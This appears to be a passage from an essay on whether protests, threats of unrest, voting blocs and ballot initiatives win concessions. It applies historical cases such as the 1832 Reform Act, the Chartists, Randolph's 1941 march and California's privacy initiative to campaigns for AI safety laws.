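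More recent work also suggests that protests change what people do next, sometimes for the worse. *The Cost of Tolerating Intolerance* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2025) estimated that a 20% increase in local attendance at German far-right protests nearly doubled hate crimes. *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age* (Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) studied France's Yellow Vests, who began organising online in 2018. Easy online organising revealed how many people might protest, but also how many of them were radicals, whose violence then drove the moderates away. A government that expects a movement to break up like this has a reason to wait before conceding.

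### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners often hear that mobilizing 3.5% of the population is enough to win. The figure comes from the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) recounts that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled a database of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and sought to overthrow a regime, drive out an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of the population took part in a single peak event.

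Chenoweth later cautioned in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) that the figure describes past movements and does not guarantee anything about future ones. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, reports a further warning that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people deliberately aim for it.

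In older campaigns, a large crowd was usually the visible part of a much larger body of support that organisers had spent a long time building. If a movement can now fill the streets through social media without that preparation, a crowd of the same size is weaker evidence of support. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that easily organised demonstrations convey less urgency than they used to. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010, though Chenoweth also attributes this to governments getting better at keeping their police and soldiers loyal.

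That loyalty is a central reason the rule concerns the fall of governments. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on the crowd, and some of them said later that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. A ruler can't stay in power once the police stop obeying. Congress doesn't need the police to do anything unusual when it declines to pass an AI law, and its members keep their seats until the next election. The database leaves out the US civil rights movement because it sought reform rather than a new regime. AI campaigners therefore can't use the rule to work out how many people they need. In the United States, 3.5% would be nearly 12 million people, and Congress has passed many laws after far smaller protests or none.

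### Letters and declarations about AI

People have been able to join many public appeals over AI safety with little effort or risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and no leading developer paused. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not stop, but the signers could not impose one themselves. The most informative signatures came from prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who had spent their careers advancing the technology and had something to lose by criticising it.

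In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A legislator could learn from this that the worry crossed party lines, but not whether any of the signers would vote against her over it. Developers went on building more capable systems.

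*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has the backing of more than 40 organisations as well as individuals. Pause AI and similar groups were predictable endorsers, but the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America also endorsed it. In Lohmann's terms, a legislator would discount Pause AI's endorsement and pay attention to the teachers'. Unlike a list of strangers, a union can also reach its members at election time. Still, a union gives up little by endorsing a declaration, and its members may care much more about pay. AI companies' own staff, some of whom signed a letter in July 2026, may have a different kind of leverage, because their employers depend on their work.

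### Fasts, marches and walkouts

Guido Reichstadter made a much greater sacrifice. In 2025 he went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing to build dangerous AI. Futurism reported that he failed to get a pause. Michaël Trazzi, who later helped organise marches in the city, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office in the same period. Both men were clearly sincere, but they were already committed activists, so managers could learn little from the fasts about how many customers or voters agreed with them. A fast can also threaten a company's reputation, though the person fasting suffers most of the harm.

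The marches drew more people, but each gave up much less. In February 2026, about 300 people in London walked from OpenAI's office to Google's and Meta's and asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. In March, marchers in San Francisco went from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. They asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit publicly to a pause and made similar demands of the other two companies. The July march made the demand conditional on rivals pausing too. Neither Yeni Şafak's report on the London march nor Futurism's on the March one mentioned a penalty for refusing or a promise from any company. The San Francisco crowd did include members of QuitGPT, which urges people to give up ChatGPT, and they could at least withhold some business.

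Later marches in London show how hard it can be to count the crowd. Yeni Şafak reported that hundreds of people joined Pause AI UK on 21 November to call for a pause and tighter regulation, while ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) put the number at roughly 1,000. Turnout had about tripled since February if the higher figure is right, but had barely grown if there were 400 people. Ministers trying to judge whether the movement is becoming a threat would draw opposite conclusions from the two numbers.

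On 5 December another group, Pull the Plug, led a march through London for tighter AI regulation and a halt to new data centres. ETV Bharat noted that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was by then already calling for urgent regulation after an AI-enabled cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. If Parliament does pass a law, the attack may well have contributed more to it than the march.

The most widespread action was a national walkout in the United States on 20 October 2026 to "freeze AI". Irreplaceable, the nonprofit that called it, had been launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. According to WTXL, a Florida television station, the organisers wanted a pause on new AI development until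 the public had more say in how it is used, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections.

The walkout brought in people from outside the AI safety movement. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, among them National Nurses United and the Women's March. But the protesters came for different reasons. Students at Florida A&M University were worried about surveillance, while the organiser in Denver told the local station Denver7 that protesters wanted a statewide moratorium and real limits on data centres. Colorado's legislature could restrict data centres and satisfy many of the Denver protesters without changing how any frontier developer tests its models. A legislator who wanted to end the protests would struggle to tell which concession would end them.

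She might also wonder what would happen if she conceded nothing. A hospital has to find replacements or turn patients away when its nurses walk out, but neither Congress nor OpenAI loses anything when students at the Colorado School of Mines walk out of class. The participants quoted by WTXL and Denver7 didn't say what they would do to legislators who refused. The organisers could point to a bill in Congress that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced it in early September, before the walkout.

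Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the movement for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982, and credits that movement with making Washington and Moscow pull back from the brink of nuclear war. The two governments signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, but only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, so the marchers deserve at most part of the credit. Their march was also too large for politicians to attribute to a few regular activists. A member of Congress who heard that two dozen people had turned up outside OpenAI, after weeks of publicity for a national walkout, could reasonably have become less worried about the next election.

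## Threats of unrest in Britain and Washington

Ministers who would ignore a peaceful march may give in if they fear that refusing will lead to riots, a run on the banks or a strike. British reformers used this fear in May 1832 and got the law they wanted, but the Chartists, a working-class movement for the vote, tried most of the same methods in 1839 and got nothing. In 1941 the American union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring tens of thousands of Black marchers to Washington, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed an executive order less than a week before the march was due.

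### How the Reform Bill got stuck

Before 1832 at most 3% of the English population could vote. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) describes how patrons effectively chose the MPs for many small boroughs, while most of the large industrial towns had no MPs. The Whigs, an aristocratic party that took office under Earl Grey in November 1830, proposed to move seats from decayed boroughs to the towns and counties and to give more property holders the vote. The Tory leaders wanted no reform. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the first bill by 302 votes to 301. Grey then asked for an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform, and won a solid majority.

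The House of Lords rejected the next bill in October 1831, and riots broke out in Derby, Nottingham and Bristol. When the Lords obstructed a third bill on 7 May 1832, Grey asked King William IV to create enough new lords to outvote its opponents. The King refused, Grey resigned, and the King asked the Duke of Wellington, a former Tory prime minister, to form a government.

### "Go for gold"

The reformers demanded that Grey return with the power to pass the whole bill. They had wide support: Aidt and Franck count more than six petitions for reform for every one against it among those English constituencies sent to Parliament between 1828 and 1831. They also had the political unions, campaigning clubs that brought together middle-class and working-class members. The best known was in Birmingham, and its leaders were prosperous bankers and manufacturers, as the historian Mark Hovell noted in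 *The Chartist Movement*, reproduced by Minor Victorian Writers.

On 10 May, 5,000 members of London's National Political Union resolved not to pay taxes in money until the bill became law. Collectors would have to seize their goods and find somebody willing to buy them. Another 1,200 people joined the union that day. The City of London's council petitioned the Commons to cut off the government's funds. An 1832 magazine in the NCSE digital collection reported that tax collection had stopped "to a considerable extent", more so in many large towns than in London.

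Two days later, delegates from Birmingham and elsewhere met at the London house of Francis Place, a retired tailor and veteran radical organiser. His papers, published as *London Radicalism 1830-1843* (1970), describe the plan. If Wellington took office, most of the delegates would go home and lead open resistance. The Londoners would avoid fighting the troops but stage enough demonstrations to keep them in the capital. The group also wanted a run on the banks, and two bankers present supported the idea although they stood to lose by it. While another man was drafting a long placard, Place wrote a shorter one that read "To Stop The Duke Go For Gold." Bill stickers were putting it up within four hours, and coaches carried copies to many parts of England and Scotland.

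Holders of Bank of England notes could exchange them for gold, and country banks depended on the Bank for their gold. On the day the placards appeared, The Spectator described an earlier panic in which a run spread to every bank in London. Place's group hoped either to frighten Wellington out of taking office or to leave him without the money to use force if he did.

A bank run also avoids much of the free-rider problem, because depositors who expect a panic protect themselves by withdrawing early. So Place needed only enough withdrawals to make other depositors nervous.

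The historian Archibald Alison put the withdrawals at £1.8 million in three days, as quoted in *To Stop the Duke Go for Gold* (2007), an extract from the memoirs of the radical George Jacob Holyoake. The magazine in the NCSE collection gave a range of one to two million sovereigns (gold coins worth £1 each) in two days. Histories of the crisis commonly put the Bank's reserve at about £7 million. If that and Alison's figure are right, the Bank lost about a quarter of its gold in three days and would have run out in another nine at the same rate.

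Wellington gave up trying to form a government on 15 May, and the King sent for Grey. According to Place, before the matter was settled, a visitor he identified as Sir John Hobhouse, the minister responsible for the army's administration, came to ask whether the public would calm down if Grey returned. Place pledged that they would if ministers made clear they would carry the bill unaltered. The evidence supported his assurance, since the demand for gold had stopped as soon as people heard that the King had sent for Grey.

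The King still hadn't promised to create new lords, and on 18 May Place wrote to Hobhouse with a new threat. He said that the organisers had lists of useful people all over the country and proclamations ready to print. He also said that if Wellington returned, towns would put up barricades and close their banks, and the soldiers would change sides within five days. Place wrote this as a forecast, but he was helping to organise much of it. The King gave his promise the same day. Most of the bill's opponents in the Lords then gave way rather than lose their majority for good, and the Reform Act became law on 7 June.

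### Riots and the election of 1831

Grey could not have come so far without the majority he won in 1831, which Aidt and Franck attribute to an earlier wave of disorder. From August 1830 to the spring of 1831, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Nearly all of this happened between the 1830 and 1831 elections. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of these incidents and counted how many were within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared the counts with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, allowing for earlier results and for differences in population, occupations and patronage.

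In Aidt and Franck's simplest estimate, each extra riot nearby raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points. At the average of 9.5 riots, this comes to about 4.5 points, or a third of the 13.7-point rise since 1830, although they describe it as about half. When they compared places that had more than one riot with otherwise similar places that had none or one, they found a larger effect of about 14 points in the places with more than one.

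They also tried to account for the possibility that riots broke out where people already favoured reform. The riots began near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the main roads, so a constituency's travelling time from Sevenoaks helps predict its number of riots. If travelling time was otherwise unrelated to the vote, this prediction can be used to isolate the riots' effect. This method gave an estimate of 2.5 points per riot, about five times the simplest estimate.

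Several checks support the idea that the riots mattered. The riots did not predict election results in 1826 or 1835, or in 1830, before most of them had happened. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no detectable difference, which fits with voters reacting to violence they had seen themselves. Aidt and Franck concluded that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the riots.

Saiegh (2024) challenged the larger estimates in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*. After reanalysing the data, Saiegh argued that the simple estimate differs from the Sevenoaks one because Aidt and Franck ignored that riots affected places differently and that the effect was not linear. In Saiegh's view, the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill nor the claim that fear of revolution moved the voters. Aidt and Franck's own *What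 Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examined the Commons vote of March 1831 and found that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important part. Some MPs also voted for reform because their areas would gain seats. Unrest in towns had some influence on MPs, but unrest in the countryside had none.

Even if the original finding is right, it doesn't show that a collective threat worked. The labourers wanted better wages and an end to the machines. They had no organised demand about Parliament, and they didn't get the vote in 1832. Voters who feared a revolution may have backed parliamentary reform to separate the discontented middle classes from the poor.

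### How far fear decided 1832

Historians who doubt that fear of revolution carried the Reform Act can point first to events in Parliament. Grey's party favoured reform before the riots and had a Commons majority for it a year before Place's placard appeared. Wellington then failed to form a government for ordinary political reasons. Sir Robert Peel, the Tories' leading figure in the Commons, had refused to head a government that would have to pass a reform bill. Without him, Wellington could not find enough ministers or hope to control the Commons. On 14 May even Tory MPs attacked Wellington for being ready to carry a measure he had always denounced. That left the King with only Grey, who would not return to office without the promise of new lords.

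The timing of the bank run also suggests that Place had less effect than he claimed. He wrote the placard on a Saturday afternoon, and the news about Grey had ended the demand for gold by the following Tuesday afternoon, so the placards had about two business days to work. People were already withdrawing gold before the placards appeared, as Place's group implied when it talked of producing a "more open and general run". The report that Hobhouse called the placard "the settler" also comes from Place. His friend George Grote, a radical and a banker, had sent him arguments that the plan wouldn't work.

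Investors' behaviour provides some independent evidence. Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015), in *How Did Britain Democratize?*, used the price of consols, British government bonds that paid fixed interest for ever. When investors fear that a government might fall or default, they pay less for its bonds, so the yield rises. At the height of the reform crisis the yield on consols reached about 3.9%, compared with 3.25% beforehand. If fear of a total default explained the whole difference, investors put its probability at

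1 − 3.25 / 3.9, or about 17%.

Investors were clearly worried, but when Dasgupta and Ziblatt searched the daily figures for lasting changes in the yield, they identified six dates, none of them in May 1832. They found that the yield rose after the French revolution of July 1830 and during the Swing riots, and dropped as results came in from the 1831 election. Their method could easily miss an eleven-day scare, and The Times did report prices moving with the news in May 1832. Still, investors seem to have regarded the 1831 election as a more important turning point than May 1832.

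Consols were about as volatile around the Chartist agitation of 1848 as around the Reform Act, but the Chartists got no reform. The comparison is rough, because a commercial crisis and revolutions abroad also unsettled the market in the late 1840s. Still, it suggests that a government can be badly frightened and refuse to make concessions.

The historian Joseph Hamburger argued in *James Mill and the Art of Revolution* (1963) that Place and his allies deliberately exaggerated the danger. This weakens the claim that Britain was close to revolution, but the threat could still have worked if its targets believed it. The state of the country also influenced Peel's refusal and Grey's firmness. Wellington had planned to pass a milder reform, so the public pressure in May probably had more effect on which bill passed, and how soon, than on whether Britain would have any reform. Aidt and Franck likewise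 accept that Parliament would eventually have reformed itself without the riots, though not in 1832.

### The Chartists in 1839

The Reform Act raised the electorate to only between 4% and 6% of the English population, and most of the working men who had campaigned for it still could not vote. In 1838 their leaders published the People's Charter, which called for a vote for every adult man, a secret ballot and annual elections, among other changes. Supporters collected about 1.28 million signatures for it and sent delegates to a Convention in London, which was to present the petition and decide what to do if Parliament refused.

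The Convention called its plans "ulterior measures". The Peel Web's *Ulterior Measures* reproduces the version published in May 1839, a list of questions for mass meetings to answer by 1 July. The Convention asked whether people would withdraw their savings, change their paper money into gold and silver, and stop paying rents, rates and taxes. It also asked whether they would buy only from Chartists, refuse to take hostile newspapers, and stop work for a "sacred month" (a general strike), and whether they had armed themselves to defend their constitutional rights.

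On 12 July the Commons voted 235 to 46 against considering the petition, according to The Victorian Web's *The Framework of Events*. The petition had far more signatures than Britain had voters, but this put little pressure on MPs because few of the signers could vote.

The threat to withdraw gold was much weaker than it had been seven years earlier. Many middle-class people who had joined in then now had the vote, and talk of arms put off most of those who might have helped again. Henry Hetherington, a Chartist publisher, told the Convention that middle-class people "invariably raised objections" to it. Birmingham's delegates, among the movement's best-connected members, resigned in the spring. Poorer Chartists had little money in the banks. The Bank of England was very short of gold that summer after heavy grain imports, and had to arrange credit in Paris. It was therefore more vulnerable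 than when Place had targeted it, but the Chartists still couldn't cause a run.

Buying only from friendly shopkeepers could hurt individual tradesmen but had little effect on the ministers and landowners who controlled Parliament. The strike could have done much more damage. Feargus O'Connor, the movement's most popular leader, had argued in the spring that men who lived off other people's labour couldn't hold out for long without it. But most labourers couldn't feed their families for a month without wages, and in some districts trade was so slack that employers would hardly have missed them. After the Commons vote the Convention set 12 August as the starting date, but reversed the decision within about a week as reports came in that many districts weren't ready. By then O'Connor also opposed the strike. The Convention instead recommended a stoppage of up to three days, and only some areas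 took part.

The Convention asked its followers what they would do, but threatened to strike before it could be sure of their answer. If each district had pledged to strike if enough others did, the Convention might have learned how weak its support was without having to back down in public. Support was also very uneven. Hovell describes a meeting at Rotherhithe in London that drew only fifty or sixty people, where one of the speakers complained that he could have filled a room six times as large in the north.

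The remaining threat was violence. The Chartist James Bronterre O'Brien told a London audience about a northern town with "a pike for every signature". Thomas Devyr watched pikes being sold in a Tyneside shop for two shillings and sixpence, and later claimed that he and others had counted 60,000 of them between August and November. Workers who spent that much on a weapon were probably serious, but soldiers with muskets had little to fear from pikes, as O'Connor himself had warned. The government sent troops north and arrested many of the leaders. In November, soldiers fired on thousands of armed Chartists who had marched into Newport in Wales, killing about twenty.

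No leading politician proposed the Charter as government policy. The reformers of 1832 had asked the King to bring back a prime minister whose bill the Commons had already passed, but the Chartists needed several hundred hostile MPs to change their minds and give the vote to people who might then use it to demand much more. Giving in seemed to require a large sacrifice and wasn't certain to end the unrest.

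O'Connor presented another petition in April 1848, after a revolution in France, and claimed that it had 5.7 million signatures. The government filled London with soldiers, police, cannon and 85,000 special constables, and O'Connor gave up the planned procession to Parliament. A Commons committee then announced that its clerks had counted fewer than two million names, including Queen Victoria, the Duke of Wellington and Mr Punch. This count is also doubtful, because the committee said that 13 clerks had worked for about 17 hours, and each would have had to count about 150 signatures a minute. Even so, MPs could now treat the movement as a joke, although the committee's figure was still higher than the number of signatures on the 1839 petition.

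### Randolph's march on Washington

When the United States began rearming in 1940, many defence companies refused to hire Black workers or offered them only menial jobs. The armed forces were segregated too. Randolph, who led a union of Black railway porters, went to the White House with other Black leaders that September to ask Roosevelt to change both policies. The administration soon announced that the army would keep its Black and white soldiers in separate regiments, and implied that the visitors had agreed.

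In January 1941 Randolph proposed that 10,000 Black Americans march through Washington for the right to work and to fight for their country. His porters, who travelled all over the country, helped spread the word, and by late spring he was promising 100,000 marchers on 1 July. Washington was segregated, and officials feared violence. The march would also embarrass a president who was presenting the United States as the arsenal of democracy against Nazi Germany.

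Roosevelt tried several responses short of an executive order. Government officials wrote to defence contractors urging them to hire Black workers. Eleanor Roosevelt, whom Randolph admired, and New York's mayor, Fiorello La Guardia, tried to talk him out of the march. When the President met Randolph and Walter White, the head of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, on 18 June, he offered to speak to the heads of the companies himself. Randolph held out for the order. In Randolph's later account, Roosevelt objected that other groups would start asking for orders of their own.

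Roosevelt also asked how many people would come, and both visitors said 100,000. White recalled in his memoir *A Man Called White* (1948) that the President looked at him for a long time, apparently trying to work out whether he was bluffing. Organisers had opened offices in several cities and were arranging transport, but they had little money and had never assembled a crowd close to that size. Nobody knows whether White was bluffing, and historians still disagree about how many people would have come.

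Even if Roosevelt saw only a one-in-four chance of a march that size, signing was the better choice if he thought the march would harm him more than four times as much as the order would. The order would annoy employers and southern Democrats, but it would cost the government little money and needed no vote in Congress. He couldn't find out how many people would march without waiting until 1 July.

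A government lawyer, Joseph Rauh, drafted the order, and Randolph sent drafts back until the text covered government jobs as well as those in private industry. On 25 June Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8802. It banned discrimination by race, creed, colour or national origin in defence industries and the government, required a clause to that effect in defence contracts, and set up a Committee on Fair Employment Practice to investigate complaints. Randolph called off the march three days later. He described it as postponed and kept his organisation together so he could revive the threat.

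The order left the armed forces segregated, which angered some of Randolph's younger supporters. It also took no action against trade unions that excluded Black workers, as Randolph had wanted it to. The committee began with a tiny staff and could not fine companies that ignored it. President Harry Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces only in 1948, after Randolph had threatened a campaign of refusal to serve.

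The evidence that the threat produced the concession is still better here than for 1832. Roosevelt resisted an order for months, then negotiated its text with the man making the threat and signed it six days before the deadline. The order's effect on employment is harder to judge. Black workers' share of war-production jobs rose from about 3% in 1942 to about 8% by 1945, but a severe labour shortage would have opened many of those jobs without the order.

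### When a threat of unrest works

| | Britain, 1832 | Chartists, 1839 | Randolph, 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Grey's return and the whole bill | The People's Charter | Equal treatment in defence jobs and the armed forces |
| Cost threatened | Bank run, unpaid taxes, revolt | Bank run, strike, boycotts, revolt | Embarrassment, possible violence |
| Who could impose it | Depositors, taxpayers, political unions | Mostly labourers with few savings | An unknown number of marchers |
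| Target's alternative | A Tory government | Arrests and troops | Persuasion, or letting the march go ahead |
| Result | The Reform Act | No reform | An order covering jobs only |

Three cases are too few to show how often such threats succeed, and the two successes differ from the failure in too many ways for anyone to say which difference mattered most. It probably helped a great deal that William IV and Roosevelt could each grant what was needed with a signature. The Chartists had to win over a hostile majority, and so would campaigners for an AI safety law unless a majority already supported one. An AI developer's chief executive who has the board's support can sign a safety commitment much as Roosevelt signed his order.

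The number of supporters mattered less than what they could withhold. Place's allies included bank depositors and two bank owners. The Chartists had over a million signatures, but their most powerful threat required the poorest people in the country to give up a month's wages. Randolph asked his followers to travel to Washington and perhaps lose a few days' pay.

The government's alternatives also mattered. Wellington couldn't form a ministry, and Roosevelt had already tried persuasion and friendly letters. In 1839, by contrast, ministers could rely on the army and the courts, and the Chartists' talk of pikes made it easier to justify using both. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that bond yields fell after the authorities suppressed the later Chartist agitations, much as they had fallen as reform progressed, so either outcome reassured investors.

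Place and Randolph could also credibly promise to end the pressure. The withdrawals of gold stopped within hours of the news about Grey, and Randolph had the authority to cancel his march. The Convention couldn't start its own strike, so ministers had little reason to think it could restrain men who were buying pikes.

Bluffing helped Randolph because Roosevelt had to decide before anyone could count the marchers. It hurt the Chartists because O'Connor handed his signatures to a hostile committee and let it announce the total.

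## Threats at the ballot box

MPs could ignore the Chartists' petitions partly because few of the signers could vote. Voters can threaten to remove a legislator at the next election or, in some places, to gather signatures and pass a law without her. Carrying out either threat is far easier for a supporter than going a month without wages, since most supporters would vote anyway.

### How 5% can outweigh a majority

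Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district, and 5,000 of them care only about a proposed law on AI safety testing. Among the other 95,000, the incumbent leads her challenger by 49,000 votes to 46,000. Of those 95,000, 60,000 mildly dislike the law, but none would change their vote over it. If the incumbent opposes the law and the challenger backs it, all 5,000 vote for the challenger, who wins by 51,000 to 49,000. If the incumbent backs it and the challenger doesn't, the incumbent wins by 54,000 to 46,000. If both back it, the 5,000 split evenly and the incumbent wins by 51,500 to 48,500. So the incumbent should back the law, even though most voters in the district would rather she didn't.

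The 5,000 can unseat her only because they outnumber her lead among everyone else. With a lead of 20,000, she could ignore them. The threat also depends on the majority staying indifferent. If backing the law drove more than 4,000 of her own supporters to the challenger, she would lose even if all 5,000 single-issue voters supported her.

Because the ballot is secret, she has to judge from past elections whether the 5,000 will carry out their threat. She also has to believe they will put one issue above all others. A Democrat who worries about AI but would never vote Republican or stay at home is no threat to a Democratic senator. A Republican senator has no reason to please him either, because he can't credibly promise to vote for her in return. To have leverage over both, he must be willing to vote against a politician he likes and for one he dislikes.

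### The Anti-Saloon League

The Anti-Saloon League organised American voters of this kind against alcohol. It began in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893 and became a national organisation two years later. The older Prohibition Party ran its own candidates, who rarely won. The League instead backed whichever candidate would vote "dry", whatever his party and even if he drank. In 1905 it campaigned against Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened one of its bills. Herrick lost, although the other Republicans running statewide won, and politicians elsewhere could see the result.

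Legislators, unlike voters, vote in public, so the League could check whether they had complied. The historian Andrew Sinclair thought national Prohibition might well have failed if Congress had voted on it in secret.

The League also exaggerated its support. One of its leaders recalled giving instructions to 13,000 sympathetic business people before a crucial vote, and claimed that their telegrams blocked the wires into Congress for three days. One man sent 75 of them, each signed with the name of a different subordinate. According to this account, Warren Harding, then a senator from Ohio, admitted he opposed the amendment but said he would vote to send it to the states because business people demanded it.

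Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and the states had ratified it by January 1919. The League's discipline probably explains why legislators who privately disagreed voted for the amendment, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. The war with Germany turned people against the brewers, many of whom were German American, and gave Congress a reason to save grain. The income tax, introduced in 1913, had made the government less dependent on taxing drink. For the repeal in 1933, Congress used specially elected state conventions instead of state legislatures, partly because supporters of repeal feared that legislators were still afraid of dry voters.

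### Turning an initiative into a bargain

MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* explains that citizens in California and 19 other states can bypass the legislature and the governor by putting a proposed law, called an initiative, directly to the voters. Sponsors can also use an initiative to bargain for an ordinary law, as the campaign for the California Consumer Privacy Act did in 2018.

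Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, and Mary Ross, a former CIA analyst, proposed a California ballot initiative to let people find out what data companies held about them and stop its sale. According to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*, they filed their final text in October 2017. In December the attorney general supplied an official title and summary, which allowed them to start collecting signatures. They had 180 days to get signatures from 365,880 registered voters, equal to 5% of the votes cast in the previous election for governor. In February 2018 they reported having a quarter of the required signatures. Under rules set out by the California Secretary of State, the legislature must hold public hearings on a proposal once it reaches that point.

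On 3 May the sponsors handed in 625,000 signatures, so the measure would qualify if 58.5% of them were valid. Officials checked a random sample, and on 25 June the secretary of state declared the measure eligible for the November ballot. The sponsors then had three days left to withdraw it.

On 21 June the Associated Press (2018) reported that the initiative's sponsors would drop it if lawmakers and Governor Jerry Brown enacted a similar law by the deadline. On 28 June the bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 69 to 0, Brown signed it, and the sponsors withdrew their measure. According to IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation*, the legislature had engaged with the sponsors only a week earlier.

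The long wait makes sense under the decision rule. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that sponsors had submitted 2,152 initiatives in California since the process began in 1911. Only 19% collected enough signatures, and voters passed 35% of those that reached the ballot. A newly filed initiative therefore has about a 7% chance of becoming law, and a qualified one has a 35% chance. Suppose an initiative would cost technology companies $1 billion and a milder statute would cost them $300 million. Their expected loss from the initiative is about $67 million when it is filed and $350 million once it qualifies. They should fight the statute in October and accept it in June, even though they would still expect to win the November vote. Accepting it also saves them the cost of a campaign, which some accounts in IVN's *California Legislature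 Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018) put at $100 million.

A threat to put a qualified initiative to voters is more credible than a threat to boycott because supporters don't have to make sacrifices after a refusal. The measure goes to the voters unless its sponsors withdraw it. Before the deadline, Mactaggart said his side was "content either way", according to Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*, so the initiative was closer to what Schelling called a warning than to a threat.

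The sponsors could also give a firm assurance, because withdrawal takes a signed notice and they would have had to collect all the signatures again to revive the measure. The right to withdraw a verified initiative was fairly new. Ballotpedia's *List of California ballot initiatives that were withdrawn after signature verification* dates it to a 2014 law. Before then, legislators who gave the sponsors what they wanted could still have faced the measure in November. State law now expressly permits "good faith bargaining" over an initiative, according to Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9604*.

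The sponsors gave some things up. The statute let companies vary their prices or services based on the data a customer provided, gave them 30 days to fix a violation before a fine, and narrowed people's right to sue, though it also let people ask companies to delete their data, which the initiative had not. Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union, whom Mactaggart had thanked for helping to write the bill, said that night that the statute "utterly fails" to provide the protection the public wanted. Legislators also kept the power to amend the law, which they would largely have lost if voters had passed the initiative.

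Few campaigns give better evidence that a threat produced a law, because the two sides announced the exchange in advance and completed it on the same day. But the threat was less collective than it looks from the 625,000 signatures. Mactaggart supplied about 98% of the campaign's $3.05 million, the campaign spent about $4.75 per signature, and the signers had no say in the deal. News that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users had also weakened the opposition, and in April Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the measure.

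### Do legislatures respond to the threat alone?

If legislators fear ballot initiatives, states that allow initiatives should have laws closer to what voters want, even when nobody files one. The political scientist Gerber (1996) modeled this effect and tested the model in *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives*.

A simplified version puts policies on a scale from 0 to 100. The legislature wants 20, the median voter (the one in the middle of public opinion) wants 60, and a campaign group wants 70. If the law stays at 20, the group can propose 70 and win, because 70 is much closer than 20 to what the median voter wants. If running an initiative costs as much as the group would pay for 25 points of policy, the legislature can pass a law at 45, and the group gains nothing by going to the ballot. If it costs only as much as 10 points are worth to the group, the legislature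 has to go to 55. The group could then win only with a proposal below 65, and that gain would be worth less than the campaign cost. Cheaper initiatives therefore win bigger concessions, and the legislature may make them before any petition circulates.

Gerber tested this on laws requiring parents' consent for a teenager's abortion. After allowing for other differences between states, she found that these laws followed the median voter's preference more closely in states with initiatives. Wikisum's *Gerber*, a set of unsigned student notes, adds that states requiring more signatures were less likely to have such a law, as the model implies. According to the notes, the opinion surveys averaged 83 people per state. With a sample that small, the estimate of support can be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

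*Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process* (Matsusaka, 2012) examined nine issues across all 50 states and found a smaller role for threats. States with initiatives were 16 percentage points more likely than the others to have the policy that most people wanted. The gap was 35 points where voters had passed an initiative on the issue, and 9 points where initiatives were available but voters hadn't passed one. The comparison can't fully rule out other differences between the two groups of states, but it suggests that the possibility of an initiative alone has a fairly modest effect.

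Losing at the ballot can also move policy away from what the sponsors wanted. When voters rejected a conservative initiative, the state was 21 percentage points more likely to end up with the liberal policy than a state without initiatives. Legislators who had been unsure what voters thought learned it from the result. Sponsors of an AI safety measure therefore have good reason to settle before the vote if they doubt it will pass. Legislators can also attack the initiative process. After voters raised minimum wages and legalised marijuana, some legislators promoted laws to make initiatives harder to use (Matsusaka 2025).

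### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

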